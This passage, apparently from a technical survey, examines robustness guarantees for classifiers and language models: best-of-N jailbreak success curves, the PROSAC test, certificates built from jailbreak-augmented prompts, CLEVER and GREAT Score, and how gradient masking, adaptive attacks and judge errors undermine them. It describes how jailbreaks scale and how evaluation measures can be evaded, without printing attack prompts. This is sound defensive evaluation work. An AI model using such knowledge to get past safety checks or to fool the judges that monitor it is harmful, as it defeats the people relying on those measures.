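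Researchers have measured this curve for best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that sends random variations of a refused prompt until one works. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports that earlier studies found a power law, in which the share of unbroken prompts falls roughly in proportion to $N^{-a}$ for some constant $a$. Differences in difficulty between prompts are enough to produce such a curve. For example, if per-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share after $N$ attempts is exactly $1/(N+1)$, or 1% after 99 attempts. If every prompt had a rate of 50%, the average in that example, almost none would remain unbroken after 99 attempts.

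Biroli disputes that the power law is exact. In experiments on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Some earlier work had also reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential approach to complete success. Biroli attributes this to the datasets' limited number of prompts. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once it is the only one on which the attack has not succeeded, the chance that it remains unbroken shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. Biroli fitted a five-parameter statistical model to 100 variations of each prompt, with 300 answers to each variation, and the model predicted the success rate for 10,000 variations with one answer each.

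The fitted values show how much the hard prompts matter. A typical prompt gave way on about 6% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B and 5% on Gemma-2-9B, but difficulty varied much more on Llama. For a prompt two standard deviations harder than typical, the fit implies a rate of about 0.15% on Llama and 1.2% on Gemma. A hundred attempts would then succeed 14% of the time on Llama and 71% on Gemma. (Biroli set the strength of the random changes separately for each model, so these figures don't show which is safer.)

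These per-attempt rates are far above the 0.3% in the earlier example, so the same fit might not work for a well-defended model. Biroli also excludes attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which use the result of one attempt to choose the next.

### A guarantee over an attack's settings

Even a single attack has settings, such as the number of steps and the step size, and a guarantee for one combination of settings doesn't cover the others. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee that covers every combination on a stated list. For each combination $\lambda$, the risk $R_\lambda$ is the probability that the model correctly classifies an image drawn from the population before the attack and misclassifies it afterward. The largest of these risks is $R^*$, and testers want to show that it doesn't exceed a threshold $\alpha$.

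The test starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe:

$$H_0:\ R^*>\alpha.$$

Testers run the attack on a sample of images with each combination of settings. For each combination, they compute a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the true risk were above $\alpha$. They declare the model safe only if the largest p-value is at most $\zeta$. This guarantees that an unsafe model passes with probability at most $\zeta$.

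Taking the largest p-value makes the guarantee easy to prove. If the model is unsafe, at least one combination has a risk above $\alpha$. The model can pass only if the p-value for that combination is below $\zeta$, which happens with probability at most $\zeta$. Testers don't need to correct for the number of combinations, since adding more can't make the test easier to pass.

Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and set $\alpha$ to 10% and $\zeta$ to 5%. By their formula, a model passes if the attack, at its most damaging settings, flips no more than about 80 of the 1,000 labels. A model with a measured risk of 9% would fail, because its true risk could still be above 10%.

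Running every combination takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a search that concentrates on the settings likely to have the highest p-values. The search can miss the worst combination, so the guarantee then requires a threshold stricter than 5%. How much stricter depends on an assumption about how smoothly the p-value varies with the settings.

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues compared nine image classifiers under four attacks, running one of the attacks with both the L-infinity and L2 distances. Larger models came out safer than smaller ones, and vision transformers safer than ResNets, an older design. Training on attacked images also generally improved safety but reduced accuracy. The 5% guarantee applies to each declaration that a model is safe, but not to this ranking. The definition of risk also favours inaccurate models, because an image that the model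 already gets wrong can't count against it, so a model that misclassified every unaltered photograph would have a risk of zero and be declared safe.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses unlisted settings, a larger change to the image or a different distance measure. Feng and colleagues fix the size of the change because no model could limit the risk if the attacker could choose any size. The guarantee also doesn't cover other attacks, so a model that passed under one gradient-based attack could still fail under Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

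### A guarantee over a distribution of prompts

For language models, testers can write a program that generates random prompts from a chosen distribution and estimate how often the model handles them correctly. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, did this for questions that require combining several facts from a text. Their program picks a chain of linked facts from a database, such as a medical one, and turns it into a multiple-choice question with supporting passages. They drew 250 prompts from each distribution and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer.

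An interval of 80% to 89% correct means that the model probably fails on 11% to 20% of the prompts in the distribution. Although each interval is called a certificate, it doesn't prove that no permitted input fails.

The choice of distribution made a large difference. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o's limits averaged 80% and 89%. When the program also shuffled the passages and added irrelevant but related ones, they fell to 62% and 74%. The limits for the smaller Phi-3 (14B) fell from 54% and 66% to 33% and 45%. Neither change involved an attacker, so untidy source material is enough to make the original intervals invalid. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) lists synonyms as another kind of realistic noise in such distributions.

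*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same statistics with hostile prompts. It tests whether a model treats people differently when two prompts differ only in a person's gender or race. Each random draw adds the same text to both prompts, in some cases a modified version of a known jailbreak. The interval bounds the probability that the two answers show no bias.

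Each interval is based on 50 draws, which limits how good a result can be. Even if a model is unbiased in all 50, the two-sided interval for its rate of unbiased responses runs from 93% to 100%. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both averaged this result on the race prompts, so the test could not separate them. A lower limit of 99% would require about 370 draws, all unbiased.

These experiments also show what can happen when an attacker leaves the distribution. On the race prompts, GPT-3.5's lower limit for unbiased answers averaged 66% with randomly modified jailbreaks, but the model gave unbiased answers only 57% of the time with the original jailbreak. The modifications had apparently weakened the jailbreak, so an attacker could do better than the average limit by using the original. The difference went the other way for GPT-4 on the gender prompts. It gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time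 with the original jailbreak, but its lower limits with modified versions averaged 80% and 96%, a weakness that testing only the original would have missed.

Chaudhary and colleagues say that their bias intervals describe average behaviour, not the worst case. Researchers can broaden the distribution of prompts, and *Lumos* (2025) includes multi-turn conversations among its examples. But a broader distribution can also hide a dangerous prompt, because the program generates that prompt less often and failures on it affect the average less.

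### Which assumptions fail first

Against a real attacker, the assumption of a fixed attack fails first, because the attacker can change the attack. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of inputs changes. If the attacker makes no input more than $w$ times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $w$. With $w=10$, a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. If the attacker always sends a prompt that the test would draw one time in a million, $w$ is a million, and the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%.

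Running more trials on a fixed benchmark doesn't show how a defense performs against attacks outside that benchmark. A thousand times as many trials would have measured Spotlighting's 1% failure rate more precisely, but they would not have revealed the rate above 95% that Nasr and colleagues reached with adaptive attacks.

Independence can fail even if the attacker stays within the tested distribution. Suppose testers report 1,000 failed attempts, made up of ten tries on each of 100 prompts. If the attack either always works or never works on a given prompt, nine of the ten tries add no information. The upper limit on the share of prompts where it works is then 3%, ten times the 0.3% that the formula would give for 1,000 independent trials. Beyer and colleagues describe common benchmarks as repetitive and say that researchers often pick subsets of prompts by undocumented criteria. Such a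 subset isn't a random sample from any clear population, and it may contain fewer distinct tests than its size suggests.

Attacks that learn from earlier attempts need a different definition of a trial. For PAIR, testers can count each complete run on a new prompt as one trial, and each run uses up to 60 answers from the target model. A thousand failed runs give a 0.3% upper limit on the success rate of a complete run within 60 answers. This guarantee is more useful than one for single attempts, but it requires up to 60,000 answers. The same number of GCG runs at default settings would require 256 million forward passes.

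Errors by the judge also weaken the guarantee. If testers know that the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers, they can correct for this by dividing the limit by $1-m$. With the original Llama Guard's miss rate of 60.9%, a limit of 0.3% becomes about 0.8%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $m$, and $m$ can change with the attack. An attack whose harmful answers the judge always accepts would have a measured success rate of zero in any number of trials.

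For bias, the judge is a weakness even without such an attack. The detector that Chaudhary and colleagues used for the gender prompts agreed with people in 76% of cases, and its disagreements went in both directions. An interval of 93% to 100% unbiased therefore describes how often the detector found no bias. People reading the same answers could get a noticeably different figure.

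## Scores estimated from how steeply the output changes

A statistical guarantee about one attack does not cover other attacks. An alternative that doesn't depend on any attack is to consider how quickly a model's output can change as the input moves away from the original. If the model's current answer scores well above the others and the output changes slowly nearby, no small change to the input can alter the answer. The CLEVER score from Weng and colleagues is based on this proof, but it has to estimate the maximum rate of change from samples.

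### The margin divided by the steepest slope

A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for every class and picks the class with the highest. Let $c$ be its choice for the original image $x_0$, and let $j$ be any other class. The margin between them is

$$g_j(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x).$$

It is positive at $x_0$, and class $j$ can't win until it falls to zero. If $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the steepest rate at which it can change, then an alteration $\delta$ lowers the margin by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$:

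$$g_j(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\; g_j(x_0)-L_j\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $g_j(x_0)/L_j$. No change smaller than the lowest of these ratios can alter the answer, so

$$\Delta_{\min}(x_0)\;\ge\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j}.$$

For example, if the runner-up class has a margin of 2 and a steepest slope of 4, the safe distance is 0.5. A third class with a margin of 3 and a steepest slope of 10 would lower the safe distance to 0.3, so the runner-up class doesn't always set the limit.

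Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved this bound in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* and presented it as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. Their proof follows the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0+\delta$ and adds up the slope along it. The measure of slope depends on the distance used in the threat model. For L2, it is the ordinary length of the gradient. For L-infinity, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once. Weng and colleagues gave a shorter proof and extended the result to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a slope that jumps at zero.

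Only the steepest slope within a ball of radius $R$ around the image is needed, as long as the claimed safe distance is no larger than $R$. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions determine the steepest slope over all inputs, even when the image is far from any of them. In their experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than those from global constants.

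The bound is exact for a linear classifier, because the slope is the same everywhere. It is usually too cautious for other classifiers, because it assumes that the margin falls along the attacker's whole path at the steepest rate found anywhere in the ball.

Finding that steepest slope is hard. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. A faster alternative is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which gives an upper bound on the slope, but typically one that is far too high.

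Overestimating the maximum slope gives a safe distance that is smaller than necessary but still valid, while underestimating it can give a distance that includes failing inputs. Measuring the slope at a sample of points can only underestimate the maximum or, with luck, match it, because no sampled slope can exceed it.

### How CLEVER estimates the slope

CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Weng and colleagues tried to correct for the underestimate by extrapolating beyond the largest slope in the sample. For one image and one target class, the algorithm is:

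1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius $R$ around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and record its size.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 sizes. Repeat the first two steps with new points until there are 500 of these maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and take its upper end point as the steepest slope.
5. Divide the margin at the image by this slope. The score is the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

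The paper used $R=5$. If the attacker would accept any wrong class, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each one and takes the smallest score.

The fourth step relies on a theorem from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If the maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a highest possible value, $a$:

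$$G(y)=\exp\!\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{s}\right\}\quad\text{for } y<a.$$

Here $G(y)$ is the probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$, and $b$ and $s$ control the spread and shape. If the slope within the ball has an upper limit, a distribution with a finite end point is the natural choice. The fitted end point $a$ lies above every maximum in the sample, and CLEVER uses it as the Lipschitz constant.

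Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test and found no significant departure from a reverse Weibull distribution for close to 100% of images on most networks, and for at least 93% on every network. This supports the choice of distribution family, but it doesn't show that the estimated end point is right. If the margin is very steep in a region that fills a billionth of the ball, the 512,000 sampled points have about a 0.05% chance of hitting that region at all. The sampled maxima would then almost certainly not reflect it, and the curve could still fit them perfectly.

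High dimensionality makes this worse. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and nearly all points drawn uniformly from a ball with that many dimensions lie close to its surface. With $R=5$ in L2, practically every sampled point is more than 4.95 from the image. Successful attacks on the ImageNet networks in the paper needed L2 changes averaging less than 1, so the estimate uses almost no slopes from the part of the ball where those failures lie.

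One batch took from 2.9 to 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card, depending on the network. At 500 batches, that is between 24 and 74 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. (GREAT Score, another attack-agnostic measure, avoids sampling slopes by using a classifier's confidence on generated images.)

### How the scores compare with successful attacks

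Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the results of successful attacks on 11 networks. For L2 they used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change leading to a chosen wrong class. They ran it separately for the class the network considered least likely, a random class, and the runner-up.

On ImageNet, with the least likely class as the target, the CLEVER score exceeded the attack's L2 distance on 25% of images for Inception-v3 and 4% for both ResNet-50 and MobileNet. With the runner-up class as the target, it did so on 15% of images for Inception-v3 and at most 1% for the other two networks. Weng and colleagues call CLEVER accurate for most images and say the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small.

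But these percentages count only the errors that this one attack could expose, so the real shares could be higher.

The averages contain larger errors. In five of the 33 combinations of network and target, the average L2 score was higher than the average distance at which the attack succeeded on the same images. All five involved small networks, trained either on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10:

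| Network | Target class | Average CLEVER score | Average distance of successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

Some of the scores in each of these averages must therefore be wrong. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average score was more than twice the attack's distance.

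Bounded ReLU is a defence that caps each unit's output. Above the cap the output is flat, so its gradient is zero. The slopes sampled at random points may therefore be gentler than those an attacker could find, although the paper doesn't test this explanation. It reports that, unlike the scores for most other networks, this network's score kept changing as the number of batches grew.

The error also affected the verdict on the defence. With the least likely class as the target, bounded ReLU raised the average score on MNIST from 1.257 to 3.312, while the attack's average distance barely changed, from 2.377 to 2.349. Weng and colleagues took such increases in the score as a sign that the defence works. On CIFAR-10, the scores and the attack distances both fell when they added bounded ReLU, so the CLEVER scores there correctly provided no evidence for the defence.

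Even when the scores are mostly below the attack distances, the two may rank models differently. For random targets on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had the lowest average score of the three networks, 0.299, but the largest average attack distance, 0.647. The score's ranking could still be right, because a better attack might find smaller changes on ResNet-50, but an evaluator can't treat the two measures as interchangeable.

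For L-infinity, the score never exceeded the attack's distance on the ImageNet networks. The average scores were roughly three to ten times smaller than the best attack's distances. Weng and colleagues suggest that such a gap may indicate an undiscovered, stronger attack, but it may equally arise because the bound is conservative.

They also tried an older estimator, by Wood and Zhang (1996), which measures the slope between pairs of sampled points instead of the gradient at each point. It did far worse. For the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, it gave an L2 safe distance of 52, although an all-black image is only 28 from an all-white one. This is probably because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the output hardly changes along it compared with the steep direction an attacker chooses.

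### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and built an example in which the estimate fails badly.

Start with an ordinary, fragile classifier $f$ that a small change can fool, and put a staircase function in front of it:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

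The function $h$ rounds every pixel value up to the next of $c$ steps. With $c=255$, the rounding is about as fine as in a normal 8-bit image, so the new model $f(h(x))$ behaves almost exactly like $f$. If $f$ fails at a distance of 0.5, the new model fails at about the same distance.

The staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point lands exactly on a jump with probability zero. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero at every sampled point. Dividing the margin by zero gives infinity, so the algorithm would return its maximum score, $R$. With $R=5$, the score would be ten times the distance at which the model fails.

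There is an obvious objection. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and the theorem behind CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow answered by replacing each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction $w$ of the step. The function is now Lipschitz continuous, but a random pixel value lands on a ramp only with probability $w$. An ImageNet evaluation with 512,000 points looks at about 77 billion pixel values. If $w$ is $10^{-13}$, the chance that even one of them lands on a ramp is below 1%. (This part of the argument assumes unlimited numerical precision.)

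The theorem still holds in this example. A ramp that climbs a full step in a fraction $w$ of its width has a slope of $1/w$, so the true Lipschitz constant is enormous. The safe distance that the theorem allows is then close to zero, which is a correct but useless lower bound. The sampling fails because the steep parts fill too little of the ball for random points to land in them.

Goodfellow adds that rounding can produce the same effect without any staircase. A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close enough to either end, the computer rounds the unit's gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so a user can't tell whether a high score means that the model is robust or that the gradients have vanished.

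This is gradient masking, which also defeats many attacks. A failed attack does not show whether the model is robust, but CLEVER reports a large safe distance when the gradient is missing.

### What the reply repairs

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score is a tool for people who have white-box access and know how their model processes an input. Such a user can see the staircase and work around it. Their method runs the transformed image $h(x)$ through the classifier as usual, but computes the gradient as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. This is reasonable when $h(x)$ is close to $x$, and it removes the zero gradients in Goodfellow's example. Goodfellow had already said that a user who knows what is causing the problem might get a reasonable estimate by removing the staircase,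 so the two sides largely agree about masking that the evaluator knows about.

They tested the substitute gradient on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. One version of the model reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. Both transformations mask gradients. These are the average L2 scores:

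| Input transformation | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so the transformations didn't make the model look more robust. They also stayed below the average distances of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which were 0.206, 0.528 and 0.661. This is an improvement on a method whose scores the staircase could push to their maximum. But the comparison covers only averages, which can hide individual scores that are too high, as the earlier results for Inception-v3 showed.

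The substitute gradient also describes a slightly different model from the one under test. Reducing a colour value to 3 bits rounds it down to a multiple of 32, so 64 stays at 64 but 63 becomes 32. An attacker who lowers a value from 64 to 63 therefore changes the classifier's input by 32 units, but the substitute gradient is calculated as if the input changed by only one. Even a perfect estimate of the classifier's slope would not give a valid lower bound for the transformed model.

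The reply also addresses saturation. Weng and colleagues measure the raw class scores instead of the final probabilities, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated output layer. Multiplying all the raw scores by a constant also changes the margin and the slope by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and the rescaling that misled attacks in Croce and Hein's experiments would not by itself affect CLEVER. But Goodfellow's example concerned sigmoid units inside the network, and using raw output scores doesn't help if those saturate. The reply says that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails" (backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients), but the dispute is about cases where it does fail.

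An evaluator may not know that a model is masking its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), an unpolished preprint, describes models that apparently learned to do this during training, without a staircase or other component that would cause it. Gomes trained one CIFAR-10 model on images altered by a one-step attack. The model then classified 88.5% of images correctly under that kind of attack but only 71% of unaltered images, which is already suspicious. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0% with half the budget.

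Such a model has no transformation for the evaluator to bypass. CLEVER might still work on it, because the masking takes a different form. Gomes found that in masked networks the loss rises sharply near the image and then drops again, which misdirects a one-step attack. Steep slopes would tend to lower a CLEVER score rather than raise it, but this is a guess, because Gomes didn't compute CLEVER scores.

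*On Extensions of CLEVER* also proposes a second version of the score. Instead of assuming the steepest slope throughout, it uses the slope $b$ at the image itself and a limit $a$ on how quickly the slope can change within the ball. For a margin $\gamma$ and L2 distance, the margin after a change of size $r$ is at least $\gamma-br-\tfrac12 ar^2$. This stays non-negative up to

$$r=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

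On a small CIFAR-10 network, the new version's average score was 0.026 for runner-up targets and 0.036 for random targets, compared with 0.024 and 0.049 for the original. The new version requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. It estimates $a$ from samples, just as the original estimates the slope.

The reply therefore at least approximately corrects for masking that the evaluator knows about, but neither extension turns the estimate into a proof. In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues likewise describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight but without a formal certificate. Methods that compute the local slope of ReLU networks exactly do give certificates, but only for small networks.

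### Transformers and discrete tokens

CLEVER scores are rare for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and there may be none for a large language model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists CLEVER among robustness metrics for language processing. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it in experiments that include ViT-B-16, an image transformer. Those experiments use a radius of 0.1 and sample only 100 points per image, compared with 512,000 in the original CLEVER paper, which makes a narrow steep region even easier to miss.

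A transformer's attention layers make it hard to prove a bound on how steeply the output changes. These layers multiply representations of different tokens together to set how much each token influences the others. The slope of a product grows with the size of the inputs, so it has no upper limit across all possible inputs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that limiting the size of the inputs solves this, but the maximum slope (the Lipschitz constant) then grows with the square root of the sequence length, so a prompt 100 times as long would have a bound ten times as high.

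Depth adds to the problem because the usual upper bound multiplies the constants of successive blocks, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains. In a hypothetical model with 32 blocks that each have a constant of 1.5, the product is over 430,000, so a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.00002. In *LipShiFT* (2025), which proposes an image transformer with certified robustness, the researchers said they knew of only one earlier work that reported a Lipschitz constant for a whole vision transformer.

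Text poses another difficulty because tokens are discrete, so there is no gradient with respect to a word. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an evaluator could run CLEVER on those numbers instead. But almost none of the sampled points would correspond to text, and the score would be a distance between embeddings. If the score for a prompt were 0.2 and the nearest embedding of any other token were 1 away, the score wouldn't cover the replacement of a single token, even if it were a proven bound. A ball around the embeddings also keeps the prompt's length fixed, so it excludes every attack that adds a suffix.

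A language model's output also fits the method poorly. Its margin compares candidates for the next token, but a refusal can begin in many ways, and a harmful answer can begin with a harmless word. A safety detector fits better because it has only two classes and a margin between them.

One solution is to measure slope against the number of edits. Levenshtein distance counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this distance to define Lipschitz constants over sentences. If one edit can change the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.5 guarantees that no two edits can change the answer. The method obtains this limit by controlling the constant of every layer, so the limit is proven rather than estimated. Luo and colleagues describe it as a way to train convolutional text classifiers,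 which are much simpler than transformers.

Measurements on language models have mostly covered parts of the network or samples of inputs. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) studies the softmax function, which attention uses to turn raw scores into weights that add up to 1. It proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2 and reports measured values of 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3. These values nearly reach the proven limit, so the limit for softmax can't be much lower, but they don't measure how steeply the whole model's output changes.

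*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two measures of slope for language models that have been heavily compressed by storing their parameters in very few bits. The product of the layers' constants is a valid upper bound but very loose. The steepest slope found in a small sample of inputs is more accurate, but it is only a lower bound, and the paper acknowledges that it reflects the gradient at specific points and not the model as a whole. A robustness certificate would need the upper bound.

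Sampled slopes may be more useful for comparing models than for setting a safe distance. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) compares a few-step text-to-image model with a slower reference model, averaging the slope over several random directions for each of 500 images. The absolute slopes depended strongly on the size of the change used to measure them, while the ratio between the two models stayed in a narrow band. But random directions can miss the steep one an attacker would choose, so the model with the lower average slope isn't necessarily harder to attack.

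*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a model's overall robustness has a guaranteed minimum if a single limit on the change in its output holds for every input and every permitted variation of that input. A slope measurement would have to establish such a limit to give this guarantee. The converse is weaker, since high overall robustness implies only that the largest changes are small on average. A small edit could still change the output completely on a few prompts.

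## Scores computed from confidence on generated data

The hardest part of computing a CLEVER score is finding the steepest slope. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) proposed a measure that doesn't need this slope. It uses only a classifier's confidence on computer-generated images, so it takes a single run of the model per image and works on models behind an online service. The score ranks some models in roughly the same order as attacks do. Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound, but their proof has a gap, and the score is not a valid bound.

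### From confidence to a distance

The quantity of interest is the average minimum adversarial perturbation over the whole population $P$ of images, not just over a test set:

$$\Omega(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\Delta_{\min}(x)].$$

An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero. Nobody knows $P$, so a generative model takes its place. This is a network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$, drawn from a normal distribution, into an image $G(z)$ of a requested class. The calculation has four steps:

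1. Pick a class $c$ at random and generate an image of it.
2. Run the classifier, whose outputs $f_k$ must lie between 0 and 1.
3. Subtract the highest confidence in any other class from the confidence in $c$. If the result is negative, replace it with zero. Multiply by $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx 1.253$.
4. Repeat for all the images and take the average.

The score for one image is therefore

$$g(G(z))=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{f_c(G(z))-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(G(z)),\;0\Big\}.$$

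If a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to the correct class and 0.2 to the runner-up, the score is about 0.63, out of a maximum of 1.253. Li and colleagues interpret these scores as L2 distances.

GREAT Score amounts to CLEVER's formula with the steepest slope fixed at $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ for every classifier, so its validity depends on whether that constant is justified.

### How well the score ranks image classifiers

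Li and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 500 generated images. They compared the order with the leaderboard's, which uses AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66. (The scores they list for generated images actually give 0.62. Their scores for real test images give 0.66.)

Computing the score for the largest models took less than 0.04 seconds per image, compared with about 60 seconds for AutoAttack. Li and colleagues report a speedup of 800 to 2,000 times, but the run times they list give ratios between about 450 and 1,800.

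Large disagreements can occur with a correlation of 0.66, as they do for five of the models. The last column gives the average distance at which the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded.

| Model | RobustBench accuracy | GREAT Score | Calibrated score | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.32% | 0.507 | 1.216 | 1.859 |
| Gowal_extra | 80.53% | 0.534 | 1.213 | 1.324 |
| Gowal | 74.50% | 0.124 | 1.116 | 1.253 |
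| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.569 | 1.199 | 1.285 |
| Ding2020MMA | 66.09% | 0.112 | 0.909 | 1.095 |

Augustin2020 ranks thirteenth of 17 on the leaderboard but second by GREAT Score. The two Gowal models differ by only 6% in attack distance, but one has more than four times the GREAT Score of the other.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different images. AutoAttack's ranking on the generated images has a correlation of only 0.73 with the leaderboard. Comparing GREAT Score with AutoAttack on the same generated images removes this difference, but the correlation falls to 0.37. Li and colleagues respond that the two methods measure different things, since GREAT Score averages a margin and AutoAttack counts failures at a single perturbation budget. That is fair, but it means a user can't substitute one for the other.

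On ImageNet, the score's correlation with the RobustBench leaderboard was 0.8, but this was based on only five models, and a random order would do at least as well about 7% of the time. RobustBench had no L2 ranking for ImageNet, so the score, which is meant to be an L2 distance, was compared with an L-infinity ranking.

The generated images were also easier than real ones. Under AutoAttack, every CIFAR-10 model was 5 to 14 points more accurate on them than on the leaderboard's test set. GREAT Score was also higher on generated images than on real test images for 15 of the 17 models. A score meant to describe the whole population is therefore probably too optimistic, even if it ranks models correctly.

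Generated images are useful when real ones are private. Li and colleagues tested six online gender classifiers on synthetic faces, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. They checked one of them, DeepFace, with Square Attack. Its accuracy under attack was 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. In this case the lower confidence-based score reflected a real weakness, although the "correct" labels came from another classifier.

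### What calibration changes

Evaluators have to convert a classifier's raw scores into confidences between 0 and 1. They can first divide the scores by a constant, here called the temperature, as in Croce and Hein's experiments. The division doesn't change the predicted label, but a low temperature pushes the confidences towards 0 and 1, and a high one brings them closer together.

To calibrate GREAT Score, Li and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on the generated images, then searched for the temperature at which the score's ranking of the models best matched their ranking by attack distance. Calibration raised the score's correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.90 and its correlation with AutoAttack on the generated images from 0.37 to 0.69.

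The calibrated score is no longer attack-agnostic, because the attack results determine the temperature. Calibration also needs the kind of computation GREAT Score was supposed to avoid. An evaluator could choose the temperature once and reuse it on new models, but the 0.90 correlation comes from the same 17 models used to choose the temperature.

The search covered temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001 and four ways of converting raw scores into confidences. The resulting correlations with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, and Li and colleagues adopted the conversion that gave 0.90. Softmax, the most common conversion, gave −0.50, meaning it tended to rank more robust models lower. With only 17 models and this many options, the 0.90 probably overstates how well the calibrated score would rank other models.

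### Where the proof fails

The constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ comes from a lemma about averaging over noise. Take any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, add normally distributed noise $z$ to its input, and average the results:

$$H(u)=\mathbb{E}_z[h(u+z)].$$

For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the slope of $H$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, however abruptly $h$ changes. When a wide cloud of noise moves a short distance, most of the old and new clouds overlap, so the average can't change much.

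In GREAT Score, the noise is the generator's input. Writing $g'$ for the margin before the multiplication by 1.253, the lemma gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_z[g'(G(z+u))]-\mathbb{E}_z[g'(G(z))]\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|u\|_2.$$

In Appendix C, Li and colleagues instead write

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_z[g'(G(z)+\delta)]-\mathbb{E}_z[g'(G(z))]\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The first formula changes the random numbers the generator uses to make an image, while the second changes the pixels of the finished image, as an attacker does. The lemma doesn't cover the second case because the pixels have no added noise.

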